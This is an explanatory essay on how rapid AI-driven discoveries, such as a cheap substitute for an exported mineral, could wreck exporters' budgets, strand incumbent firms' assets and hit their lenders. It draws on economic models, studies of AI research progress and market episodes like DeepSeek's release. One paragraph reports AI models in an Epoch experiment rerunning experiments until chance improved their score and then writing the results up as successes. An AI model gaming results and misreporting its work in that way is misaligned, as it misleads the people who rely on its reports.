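# Economic instability from sudden, beneficial AI-driven discoveries

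## What a destabilising upside shock is

An upside shock is a sudden change that raises the world's total income but imposes large losses on some firms or states. For example, a cheap synthetic replacement for a mined mineral would benefit everyone who buys the mineral, but the countries that mine it would lose income, perhaps so much that their governments could no longer pay salaries. The losers are incumbents, meaning firms, industries or states whose income depends on the existing way of doing things.

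Interest in the subject has grown with AI, because AI systems that do research might deliver many such inventions close together. In a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, quoted in *On The Adolescence of Technology* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that even if the world deals with the other dangers and enjoys a century of progress in a decade, people will still have to face the problems that such a pace creates, and that these "may come at us fast". His examples are biology, unhealthy ways of living and the loss of human purpose. He does not list lost export revenue, which many governments have a more immediate reason to worry about. According to *The State of Commodity Dependence 2025*, a survey by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, 95 of 143 developing economies depend on commodities, meaning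 that energy, mining and farm products make up more than 60% of the goods they export.

### Three conditions, and four things that fail them

An upside shock must meet three conditions. It must raise the world's total income, after subtracting the losses it causes. Those losses must fall on a few firms or states, since a billion people can each lose a dollar without anyone defaulting on a loan. And the change must come faster than the losers can adjust, which takes some much longer than others. A shop can change its stock in a month, while a government that has never needed an income tax has to write one, hire people to collect it and wait until there are incomes worth taxing.

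Harmful uses of AI, such as designing a pathogen or shutting down a power grid, are not upside shocks because they make the world poorer. The obvious remedy is to stop them, whereas blocking a cheap substitute for an export would protect the exporter by taking the gain away from everybody else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper on what follows if AI compresses decades of research into a few years, lists destructive technologies and abundance as separate challenges. Its discussion of abundance focuses on the risks that a few people will keep the gains or that entrenched interests will block them. An upside shock doesn't fit neatly under either heading, because the abundance itself does the damage.

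From inside an exporting country, a fall in world demand looks much like an upside shock, because the price of its export drops in either case. But in a world slump most people get poorer together, and the exporter has two advantages that it lacks when a new substitute displaces its product. Demand usually recovers, so borrowing to cover the gap can make sense, and the goods the country imports get cheaper too. A new substitute for copper, by contrast, doesn't lower the price of wheat. Di Pace, Juvenal and Petrella (2022), in *Terms-of-Trade Shocks are Not all Alike*, found that swings in world economic activity explain up to 24% of the variation in developing economies' export prices and 30% of the variation in their import prices.

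Automation has historically raised total income and left some people worse off, but it has been slow. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a paper on how automation affects public budgets, uses the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, as its measure. Worldwide, that share of corporate income fell by about 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2012, or 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, which is slow enough for much of the change to happen as people retire and others choose different trades. In the paper's benchmark scenario for AI, which is an illustration, not a forecast, private firms automate a further 5% of their tasks, about as much as the whole earlier decline. If that took three years instead of thirty-seven, it would be fast enough to count as an upside shock, but it would meet the second condition only if the losses were concentrated in a few places, such as countries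 that depend on exporting clothes sewn by low-paid workers.

The bursting of an investment bubble differs from the arrival of a substitute, which destroys income that people were actually receiving every year. In a bubble, investors bid up shares because they expect large future profits, and the shares fall when those profits fail to appear. The world can still produce as much as before, but people have lost wealth they thought they had. Both kinds of loss can happen together, since a real discovery can sink the shares of the firms it replaces.

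### The exporting state

Suppose a state's exporters are the world's only sellers of a mineral. They sell 10 million tonnes a year at $100 a tonne, and each tonne costs $40 to produce, including a normal return to investors. The other $60 is rent, which is income from an asset or product above what it costs to produce. *Total natural resources rents (% of GDP)*, from the French development research foundation FERDI, explains that the World Bank estimates resource rents the same way. It subtracts the average unit cost, including a normal return on capital, from the price and multiplies the result by the quantity. Here that gives $600m a year. A government can tax rent very heavily without closing a mine, because the owners still cover their costs. This one takes 80%, or $480m, and ordinary taxes bring in another $320m, for a total budget of $800m.

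Now a laboratory finds a substitute that anyone can make for $55 a tonne. Buyers won't pay more than that for the mineral, so its price falls to $55. The mines still cover their costs of $40 a tonne, so they keep running with the same workers and output. But the rent falls to $15 a tonne, or $150m a year, and the state's 80% share falls to $120m. The government loses $360m a year, or 45% of its budget.

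Economists would call this a collapse in the country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. Exporting a tonne used to pay for $100 worth of food and medicine and now pays for $55 worth.

The buyers save $45 on each of the 10 million tonnes, or $450m a year, which equals the $360m lost by the state plus the $90m lost by the mine owners. On the tonnes already traded, the substitute therefore only transfers money to the buyers. The gain in total income comes from the extra tonnes that people buy at $55 but did not buy at $100.

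The number of extra sales depends on elasticity, the percentage change in purchases when the price changes by 1%. Suppose that each 1% fall in price raises purchases by 0.4%. A 45% fall would then raise sales by 18%, or 1.8 million tonnes, though this is only a rough guide for so large a drop. The new buyers would have paid between $55 and nearly $100 a tonne, so they gain about $22.50 a tonne on average, or roughly $40m a year. With twice the elasticity, they would gain about $80m. The invention is a real improvement in both cases, but at the lower elasticity it transfers $450m while creating only $40m of new income.

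The buyers' $450m is a windfall, a large gain in income that its recipients did not plan for and cannot count on lasting. Spread over millions of customers, it is welcome but hardly noticeable. A windfall can also go mostly to one firm or country. If a single firm held the patent and could make the substitute for $30, it would earn $25 of rent on every tonne it sold. If the substitute needed some other mineral found mostly in one country, that country's government revenue would rise suddenly. Research on the resource curse, the claim that resource wealth tends to leave countries worse off, gives reasons to doubt that this would be entirely good news.

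### How growth can make a country poorer

The example takes one market and holds everything else still. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, get the same result for a whole world economy. In their model, world output Y comes from skilled labour L, which the rich countries have, and natural resources N, which the exporting country has:

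Y = L^γ × N^(1−γ)

The exponents double as shares of income. With γ at 0.8, skilled workers earn 80% of world income and the resource exporter earns 20%. An invention that lets skilled labour do some of the work of resources raises γ. Output then grows at the rate Y × ln(L/N), which is positive only where resources are scarcer than skilled labour, and only there do producers bother to adopt the invention. The exporter's terms of trade are (1−γ)Y/N, and they change at the rate

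[(1−γ) × ln(L/N) − 1] × Y/N

The term with the logarithm is the gain to resource owners from a bigger world economy, which pays more for resources, and the −1 is their loss from receiving a smaller share of it. Suppose there is twice as much skilled labour as resources and γ rises from 0.80 to 0.81. World output rises by 0.7%, but the exporter's share of it falls from 20% to 19%, so its income falls by 4.3%. For the exporter to gain, skilled labour would have to outweigh resources by about 150 to 1 in the model's units. The exact threshold depends on the form of the equation, and the model holds the supply of resources fixed, so these numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates. The model covers the rise in income and the concentrated loss, but not how quickly they happen.

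Korinek and Stiglitz point out that when winners and losers live in one country, the government can tax the winners to compensate the losers, and everybody can end up better off. No institution can do that between countries. Their example is a group of oil exporters that use their earnings to buy food, for whom, they write, "the consequences could be dire".

### What decides the damage

If the state with the $800m budget had mined a mineral that cost $90 a tonne to dig up, the rent would have been only $100m, the state's share $80m and its budget $400m. A price of $55 would then close the mines and put the miners out of work, but the treasury would lose 20% of its revenue, compared with 45% for the low-cost producer. When the price falls, the most profitable deposits keep people at work but cause the largest loss of public revenue. UNCTAD's count of 95 economies is therefore only a rough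 guide to who is exposed, because a country that exports coffee from thousands of small farms may depend on commodities but collect very little rent.

The speed of the price fall also matters. If the price fell evenly over ten years, the government would lose another $36m each year, or 4.5% of its original budget, a gap that a finance minister could try to fill. By the tenth year the same $360m would be missing, but the total loss over the decade would be $1.98bn, against $3.6bn if the price fell at once. Even with a slow fall, replacing all the lost revenue by year ten would be hard. Ordinary tax revenue would have to grow from $320m to $680m, or nearly 8% a year; at 3% a year it would reach about $430m. The example also leaves out any extra economic cost caused by the speed itself, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think plausible in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

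Savings last longer when the price falls slowly. Ignoring interest, a $720m fund covers the full loss for two years if the price drops overnight and for almost six if it falls gradually. Six years is enough time to phase in a new tax or let a public payroll shrink as people retire. Borrowing is a weaker substitute because lenders can also see that the old price is not coming back.

### The case that economies absorb this

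A reasonable objection is that these shocks don't need a special name. When a substitute replaces a mineral, buyers gain every dollar the exporter loses. Export prices rise and fall all the time, and when one collapses, the exporter's currency weakens, its other exports become cheaper abroad, and workers and capital move into producing them. On this view, the substitute causes an ordinary transfer that is painful for some but soon over.

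The best evidence for that is *How Important Are Terms-of-Trade Shocks?* (Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, 2018), which estimated a separate statistical model for each of 38 countries to trace how the economy moved after an unexpected change in its terms of trade. Such changes explained less than 10% of the movements in economic activity, compared with 30% to 50% in earlier theoretical models.

Di Pace and colleagues think the problem is the use of a ratio. When export and import prices rise together, the terms of trade barely move, so a shock to the economy doesn't show up in the data. They measured the two prices separately in a sample of developing economies and found that together they account for around 30% of fluctuations in output, and that export prices matter more and have longer-lasting effects. Their estimate is more relevant to a substitute for an export, which lowers the price of that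 export and leaves import prices unchanged.

Even the 30% estimate may be a poor guide to the damage from a permanent price fall. It is a share of ordinary fluctuations, averaged over years in which most price changes were modest or temporary, so it could be low even for a country that a permanent 45% fall would ruin. Both studies also look at output. In the worked example, output measured at constant prices would hardly move at first because the mines produce as many tonnes as before, yet the government would lose nearly half its money.

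Better evidence would come from cases where one export price fell a long way and stayed low for reasons unrelated to the world economy. Di Pace and colleagues used historical documents and newspapers to identify 23 price episodes with causes of that kind, such as the 1986 rise in coffee prices after droughts in Brazil. Droughts end, however, so a study using the same method would need to find lasting losses. It would also need to follow public spending, debt and output for perhaps a decade, comparing exporters of the same commodity that differed in how much they relied on rent and how much they had saved. The ordinary-transfer view would be right if the countries hit hardest caught up with similar countries within a few years, whatever their savings. The evidence would count against that view if the damage was greater where the rent was larger and the price fell faster, and smaller where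 there was a fund to draw on.

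## How suddenly AI-driven discoveries can arrive

The case for expecting AI to cause abrupt upside shocks has three premises: AI speeds up discovery, the discoveries come close together, and they reach the market quickly. Researchers have developed the first in the most detail. But the third matters more to a state that depends on mineral rent, because a discovery that stays in the laboratory for twenty years gives the state twenty years to prepare.

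### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the total amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows hundreds of times faster, because developers keep training larger models, finding more efficient ways to run them and buying more chips. While AI does only a small part of the world's research, its growth adds little to total research effort. Once AI can do about as much research as all human researchers, total research effort grows at nearly the AI rate.

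To turn research effort into technology they use a standard equation from growth economics, in which A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant:

growth rate of A = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

The exponent of 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 68%. The exponent of −2.4 allows for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. If research effort grows at 4% a year, technology settles into growth of 1.25% a year. For a century of progress to happen in a decade, technology would have to grow ten times as fast. Research effort would then have to jump about 21-fold at the start and rise by 40% a year, a total increase of roughly 600-fold over the ten years. In the cautious scenario, developers can't make training runs any bigger and AI doesn't speed up AI research. Even so, once AI research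 effort has caught up with human effort, it grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. According to the equation, that would produce more than three hundred years of progress.

The equation counts only thinking, but research also needs laboratories, pilot plants and trials that have to happen one after another. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by supposing that physical limits raise the required effort another tenfold, which still leaves far more effort than needed. The tenfold figure is a guess, and a footnote in their paper shows that their conclusion depends heavily on it. If the extra researchers first do all the work they can divide among themselves, until nearly everything left has to wait for an experiment, each further doubling of effort adds the same small amount to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold increase then yields growth of about 20% a year, not far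 above the 15% that would count as ten times the normal pace in this version. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case then no longer looks clear, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

They also reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so enormous advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could add up to a century of progress even if medicine made none. That may be right about the total, but a century of progress in mathematics wouldn't reduce a copper exporter's income. The discoveries that could hurt exporters are in materials, energy and farming, where someone has to make and test the new product. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less explosive progress wherever experiments are slow or expensive, although they say simulation can often replace experiments in some fields, including materials science.

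### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Faster scenarios add a feedback loop, in which better AI makes AI researchers more productive and so produces better AI sooner. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a loop would keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or computing power. With their estimates filled in, the condition is a product of three elasticities:

return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to better algorithms > 1

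They put the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources spent improving them have both been tripling each year. They estimate the response of ability to algorithms at about 6.5, from the relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability from the research group Epoch AI. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, the remaining term must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

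They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point. The product is then a little under 0.6.

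Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over a period in which the return was rising, so the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones. The return to research is also uncertain. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than algorithms are improving, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

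Missing the threshold doesn't refute MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose cautious scenario has no such loop, but it does make the most abrupt versions of the argument less likely for now. The Cunningham paper's distinction between narrow and broad ability is more useful for exporters. AI could improve very fast at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, without improving as fast at other work. The paper treats this uneven acceleration as more likely in the near term, and gives the example of breakthroughs in computational chemistry that enable new materials while messier fields progress slowly.

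The same paper explains why speed itself might do harm. Workers need time to move between industries, and some economists argue that the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports that cost many manufacturing regions their jobs, did more damage because it came so quickly. Regulators, courts and parliaments also work at their own pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare speeding up technology to slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. If invention went ten times faster, it would be like keeping today's pace of invention while everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, and a finance ministry would have to write its new tax law in those hours. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate how large these harms would be.

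### What AI researchers can do now

AI systems have improved very quickly at long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI completes half the time. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, a roughly 1,400-fold increase, according to *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter issue by a co-founder of Anthropic. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast and were becoming harder to measure.

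Inventing something new is a harder test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method for AI systems. The target was the improvement that human researchers had achieved in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each model got 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access. Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups presented the results as successes.

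Newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, also fell short of its result, which suggests that carrying out a known idea is still difficult. This was one task with one target method, and Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. Other evidence fits with theirs. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which draws on two case studies, AI agents already make progress where success is easy to verify. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two newest, some of Epoch AI's own work and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

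AI is already speeding up research in which a program can score each attempt. The search for a better catalyst can fit this description if a simulation accurately predicts how catalysts behave, but it fits much less well if every candidate needs a week in a furnace.

### From a discovery to a lost export

If a laboratory finds the $55 substitute from the worked example, four dates matter to the exporting state. The first is the discovery, when somebody has a working sample or design. The second is the credible announcement, when outsiders believe the result because they have repeated it or because a firm with money at stake has committed to it. The third is cost parity, when a plant can make the substitute as cheaply as the mineral sells. The fourth is when installed capacity, meaning finished factories, is large enough to move the market price.

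Shares in mining firms can fall on the afternoon of the announcement, because their value depends on income decades ahead. The mineral may get cheaper if people with stockpiles decide to sell, or more expensive for a while if mining firms cancel new mines before the factories exist. Export revenue usually takes longer to fall, because buyers who need the mineral this year still have to buy it.

The factories can wipe out the treasury's revenue from the mineral without replacing the mines. In the example the mines keep producing 10 million tonnes a year, so anything the factories make adds to supply. At the elasticity of 0.4 used there, selling 10% more takes a price cut of about 25%. Factories that made only 1 million tonnes would therefore bring the price down from $100 to about $75 and cost the treasury $200m a year. At 1.8 million tonnes, less than a fifth of what the mines produce, the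 price reaches $55 and the whole $360m is gone. These numbers are rough, but they show why revenue can fall suddenly after years in which the substitute was made only in small amounts. Synthetic nitrate and shale oil both had long gaps between a working method and enough output to push prices down sharply.

### When a computer can check the result

In mathematics and software, a discovery can be credibly announced almost as soon as it is made. The clearest recent case is HAWK, a method for proving that a digital message comes from its sender. A team that included researchers at Leiden University designed it to resist future quantum computers, and Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental. The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a national standard. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation,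 NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK among the nine remaining candidates. NIST expected the next round of review to take about two years.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in the mathematics behind HAWK, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For a small test version of HAWK, the effort needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The full-size versions were still infeasible to break, but they were much weaker than their designers had believed. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme the next day because repairs such as doubling its parameters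 would have made it uncompetitive (The Hacker News, 2026).

The single day makes the episode look faster than it was. Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, so they had at least four weeks to check it in private. They also had little to lose, because nobody had deployed HAWK and no customers had to switch. An attack on a code makes a product worthless without providing a better one, and it can take full effect on the day people believe it. A substitute for a mineral, such as a cheap replacement for copper, can't do so until factories are in place.

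HAWK is better evidence that discoveries can come close together. After succeeding with HAWK, Anthropic applied the same model to other ciphers, and it soon found stronger attacks on weakened versions of several. A company that can pay for the computing can run a model on twenty problems at once, while a team of human experts would need years to train a second team for a neighbouring problem. Anthropic notes that systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic itself settled several open problems in mathematics within a few months of each other.

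Human checking still slows the arrival of AI-driven discoveries. Mythos Preview needed about a week to find a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Two researchers then needed nearly a month, and several hundred hours of work, to become confident that the attack was correct. The attack on HAWK was easier to check, because anybody can run it, recover a key and use the key to sign a message. Checking a hundred proposed materials is closer to checking the AES attack, and a chemist also has to make the materials first.

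### Drugs and materials

Medicine has the best-documented delays between discovery and sale. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which the site last checked in November 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the FDA, the US drug regulator. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The biotechnology firm Nimbus selected it in 2020 after using physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Nimbus later sold it to the Japanese company Takeda. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-discovered drug is disputed, and Nimbus's head of research declines to call it the first approved AI drug.

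For a drug, approval matters more than cost parity. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date of the FDA's decision, more than six years after the discovery. The credible announcement has already come, from a direct comparison in which 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 14% on Bristol Myers Squibb's rival drug Sotyktu. Sotyktu earned $291m worldwide in 2025, so approval of zasocitinib would hurt Bristol Myers Squibb without threatening the company's survival.

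Other candidates are further behind. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring. In a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. The first patient in the final-stage trial took the drug in September 2026, and the trial registry lists October 2029 for the main results. Patients in that trial are treated for a year, and extra thinking by AI can't shorten that. Generate Biomedicines, which used AI to optimise an antibody for severe asthma, should have its main results in late 2028 or early 2029.

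Trials also remove most candidates. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, a third of those pass the second, and 25% to 30% of the remainder pass the third, leaving 6% or 7% of the original candidates. But a long wait doesn't spread discoveries out. If AI produced fifty successful drugs in one year and each needed eight years of testing, all fifty would reach patients in the ninth. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that fixed delays would postpone the century of progress, not prevent it. Incumbents would get eight years' notice, but the change would then be as sudden as it would have been without the delay.

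The best-known AI result in materials science, from Google DeepMind's GNoME, is still at the discovery stage. In 2023 GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta uses GNoME to argue that AI extends existing science without replacing its concepts. Most of the predicted crystals were known structures with one element swapped for another, often its neighbour on the periodic table. He also cites a study of 41 million papers in which AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than other research, apparently because AI draws scientists to problems with plenty of existing data.

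That is a serious argument against expecting AI to produce the next theory of relativity. It is less reassuring for a mining state, because manufacturers could stop buying an expensive element by substituting a cheaper one in a known structure. The concentration of research in fields with good data could even make substitutes for the best-studied minerals arrive closer together. The stronger reason for calm is that GNoME predicted only whether a crystal would be stable. Someone still has to make the material, test whether it conducts or resists heat as well as the original, and produce it by the tonne at a competitive price.

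### How fast new products spread

The standard historical estimate of how long technologies take to spread comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), in which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer ones faster than older ones. The average overstates the time a mineral exporter would have, because it includes poor countries that adopted railways or electricity very late. The exporter's price depends on a few large industrial buyers, who are usually among the first to switch. The finding that lags have been shortening is therefore more useful here than the average.

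Solar power shows how long cost parity can take even for a very successful technology. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. The price has therefore fallen by about 10% a year. A substitute that started at $100 a tonne and fell in price at that rate would take five to six years to reach $55.

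Once a substitute is cheap enough, the pace depends on how fast factories can be built. Power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, not counting permits, and Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in ten months. The pace also depends heavily on how many are built at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that can copy themselves in two years and devote three-quarters of their output to doing so, which doubles their number about every two and a half years. At that rate, an industry starting with a single plant making 100,000 tonnes would take about ten years to reach the 1.8 million tonnes that bring the price in the example down to $55. If outside investors paid for all eighteen plants at the same time, it would take one to three years, and the exporting state could watch them being built.

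## Losses to established firms and their lenders

In the worked example, the mining companies' shareholders lose money as soon as investors believe in the $55 substitute, before the treasury loses any revenue. The owners keep a fifth of the rent after tax, which is $120m a year at the old price and $30m at the new one. Investors who want a 10% annual return and expect the income to last would pay $1.2bn for the first income and $300m for the second. A 45% fall in the mineral's price therefore cuts the value of the owners' rent by 75%.

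### From lost rent to unpaid loans

A firm that earns only a normal return can still lose the value of its plant. Suppose a chemical plant sells its product for $100 a tonne, spends $50 on running costs and needs the other $50 to recover the cost of building it, including a normal return. If a rival's invention brings the price down to $55, the owners will keep the plant open because each tonne still sells for $5 more than its running costs. But that $5 is only a tenth of what they need to recover their investment. The plant has become a stranded asset, an investment that loses its value before the end of its expected life, even though nobody has lost a job. If the price fell to $45, below running costs, the plant would close and its workers would lose their jobs.

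A firm's debt determines how much of its loss passes to its lenders. A firm with assets worth 100 and debts of 70 has 30 left for its shareholders. If a discovery elsewhere cuts the value of the assets by 20%, to 80, the shareholders' stake falls to 10, a loss of two thirds. If the assets fall by 35%, to 65, the shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose 5, or about 7% of what they lent. If the firm had borrowed only 30, its lenders would lose nothing unless the assets fell by more than 70%.

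A firm can have trouble with its lenders well before they lose anything. After the 20% fall, the firm owes 87.5% of what it owns, and a lender whose loan comes due may refuse to renew it. The firm then has to sell assets to buyers who have read the same news, which pushes the assets' value down further. Lenders also have debts. A bank that financed the loan of 70 with 63 from depositors and 7 of its own money would lose 5 of that 7. Banks guard against this by lending to many borrowers, but that works less well if one discovery hurts many of them at once.

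### What a rival's invention usually costs

*Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) measures how much established firms lose in ordinary times when rivals innovate. The researchers valued each patent by how the owner's share price moved in the days after the US patent office granted it. For every listed firm, they added up the value of its rivals' patents, relative to the rivals' size, and followed the firm for five years. The sample covers about 15,800 firms between 1950 and 2010.

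When rivals' innovation was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation, a firm's profits were 3.8% lower after five years than they would otherwise have been. Its output was 5.1% lower and its workforce 2.7% smaller. The losses grew over time, with profits down 1.6% after one year and 3.0% after two. A firm that innovated more itself gained 4.6% in profits over the five years. When Kogan and colleagues weighted patents by later citations instead of by share prices, the harm to rivals disappeared. They suggest that citations reflect an invention's scientific value, which can help a whole industry, whereas share prices reflect the profit it brings to its owner.

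The study acknowledges that these are correlations, and fast-growing firms may simply patent more. The average effect is small enough for shareholders to absorb. If the firm with debts of 70 lost 3.8% of the value of its assets, its shareholders' stake would fall from 30 to about 26 and its lenders would lose nothing. A discovery that replaced the firm's main product would be far outside the range that produced this average, and the study can't show whether the damage grows in proportion to the size of the discovery.

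Owning a little of every firm only partly protects an investor, because gains on the innovators don't fully cover losses on the incumbents. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012) explain why in *Displacement risk and asset returns*. Some future profits will belong to founders and workers who are not yet in the market, and today's investors can't buy a share of those profits in advance. Nobody can therefore fully insure against the damage innovation does to existing firms' profits and the value of older workers' skills. They call this displacement risk. It may help explain why shares have returned so much more than safe bonds, since investors want higher returns for a risk they can't diversify away. Even owning the innovators isn't full protection, because part of the gain goes to the inventors, as Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2021) argue in *Left Behind*.

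### Why share prices rise and then fall

The new firms' shares can crash too, even when their technology succeeds. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) argue that this can happen even when investors are rational. At first only a few small firms use a new technology, so if it disappoints, most people's wealth is unaffected. Good news about the technology raises expected profits and share prices, but it also makes the whole economy more likely to adopt it. Any remaining doubt about how productive it is then becomes a risk to everybody, so investors demand a higher return for holding shares and will pay less for them.

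Suppose a firm will earn 10 a year forever and investors want a 10% return, so they value it at 100. Good news raises its expected earnings to 11, but wide adoption raises the required return to 12%. The firm is now worth about 92. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, established firms' shares also fall, though by less. They found this pattern around 2002 for the internet and around 1857 for American railways. They add that people notice these crashes only in hindsight, because they study the technologies that succeeded and ignore the many that never spread.

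Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its original code. Prices crashed only when the economy had to decide at one fixed date whether to adopt the technology, because a little good news just before that date could switch the decision from never adopting to adopting immediately. When firms could adopt at any time, the risk rose smoothly and share prices climbed throughout. The dotcom crash also doesn't fit the theory well, because profits fell sharply along with prices, while the theory requires expected profits to keep rising as prices fall. Gutierrez and Ready's objection is convincing for the model's standard settings, so a falling share price is more likely to mean that investors expect lower profits. Investors can be wrong about that, and the two market episodes below help check whether they were.

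### DeepSeek and Nvidia

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that anyone could download and run. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science questions. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output, compared with $60 for o1-preview. It also reported very low training costs, which some analysts doubted. Investors concluded that AI developers might need far fewer chips than planned. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17% of its value, or $589bn, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*, which describes it as the biggest one-day loss for any company. Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10%.

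Nvidia's accounts never showed the lost demand. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue rose from $44bn in early 2025 to $82bn a year later. By the summer of 2025 its shares were above their old price. Cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. In the mineral example, a 1% price cut raised purchases by only 0.4%, so buyers spent less in total. For AI computing, the extra use more than made up for the lower price, although new kinds of software that run models for hours also added to demand.

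Results for model developers were more mixed. The share of OpenRouter traffic going to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but the amount going to them grew nearly fortyfold. Taboga concludes that freely available models shift rents within the AI industry without eliminating them. He compares this with free software in the 1990s, which took business from some sellers but increased demand for databases, support and cloud computing. Customers of AI companies also pay for reliability, legal guarantees and tools that fit their existing systems, which a rival doesn't acquire by matching the model.

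A second Chinese release suggests that firms are more exposed when they sell little besides the product facing new competition. In July 2026 Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which performed close to the best American models but was not especially cheap. Nvidia's shares fell 4.6% over the next two days. Shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which sold similar models and little else, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but earn most of their money elsewhere, lost about 1% each. Taboga warns that company results and news about the war between the US and Iran affected prices in the same days, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the release. The pattern still makes sense, and it is discouraging for a copper producer, which depends on one product.

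### A scenario in which AI succeeds

A piece of fiction caused the second episode. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published on 22 February 2026, is an imaginary memo from June 2028. In it, AI has done everything its supporters hoped for, but American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. Laid-off workers then spend less, which reduces other companies' sales and pushes them to automate too.

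The scenario describes software companies losing their economic rents. Customers can win a 30% discount just by credibly threatening to build a replacement, and companies that pay per user cancel licences when they cut staff. Investors had bought many of these software firms with borrowed money, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In the scenario, the customer service company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5bn loan, and its lenders mark the loan down to 58 cents on the dollar.

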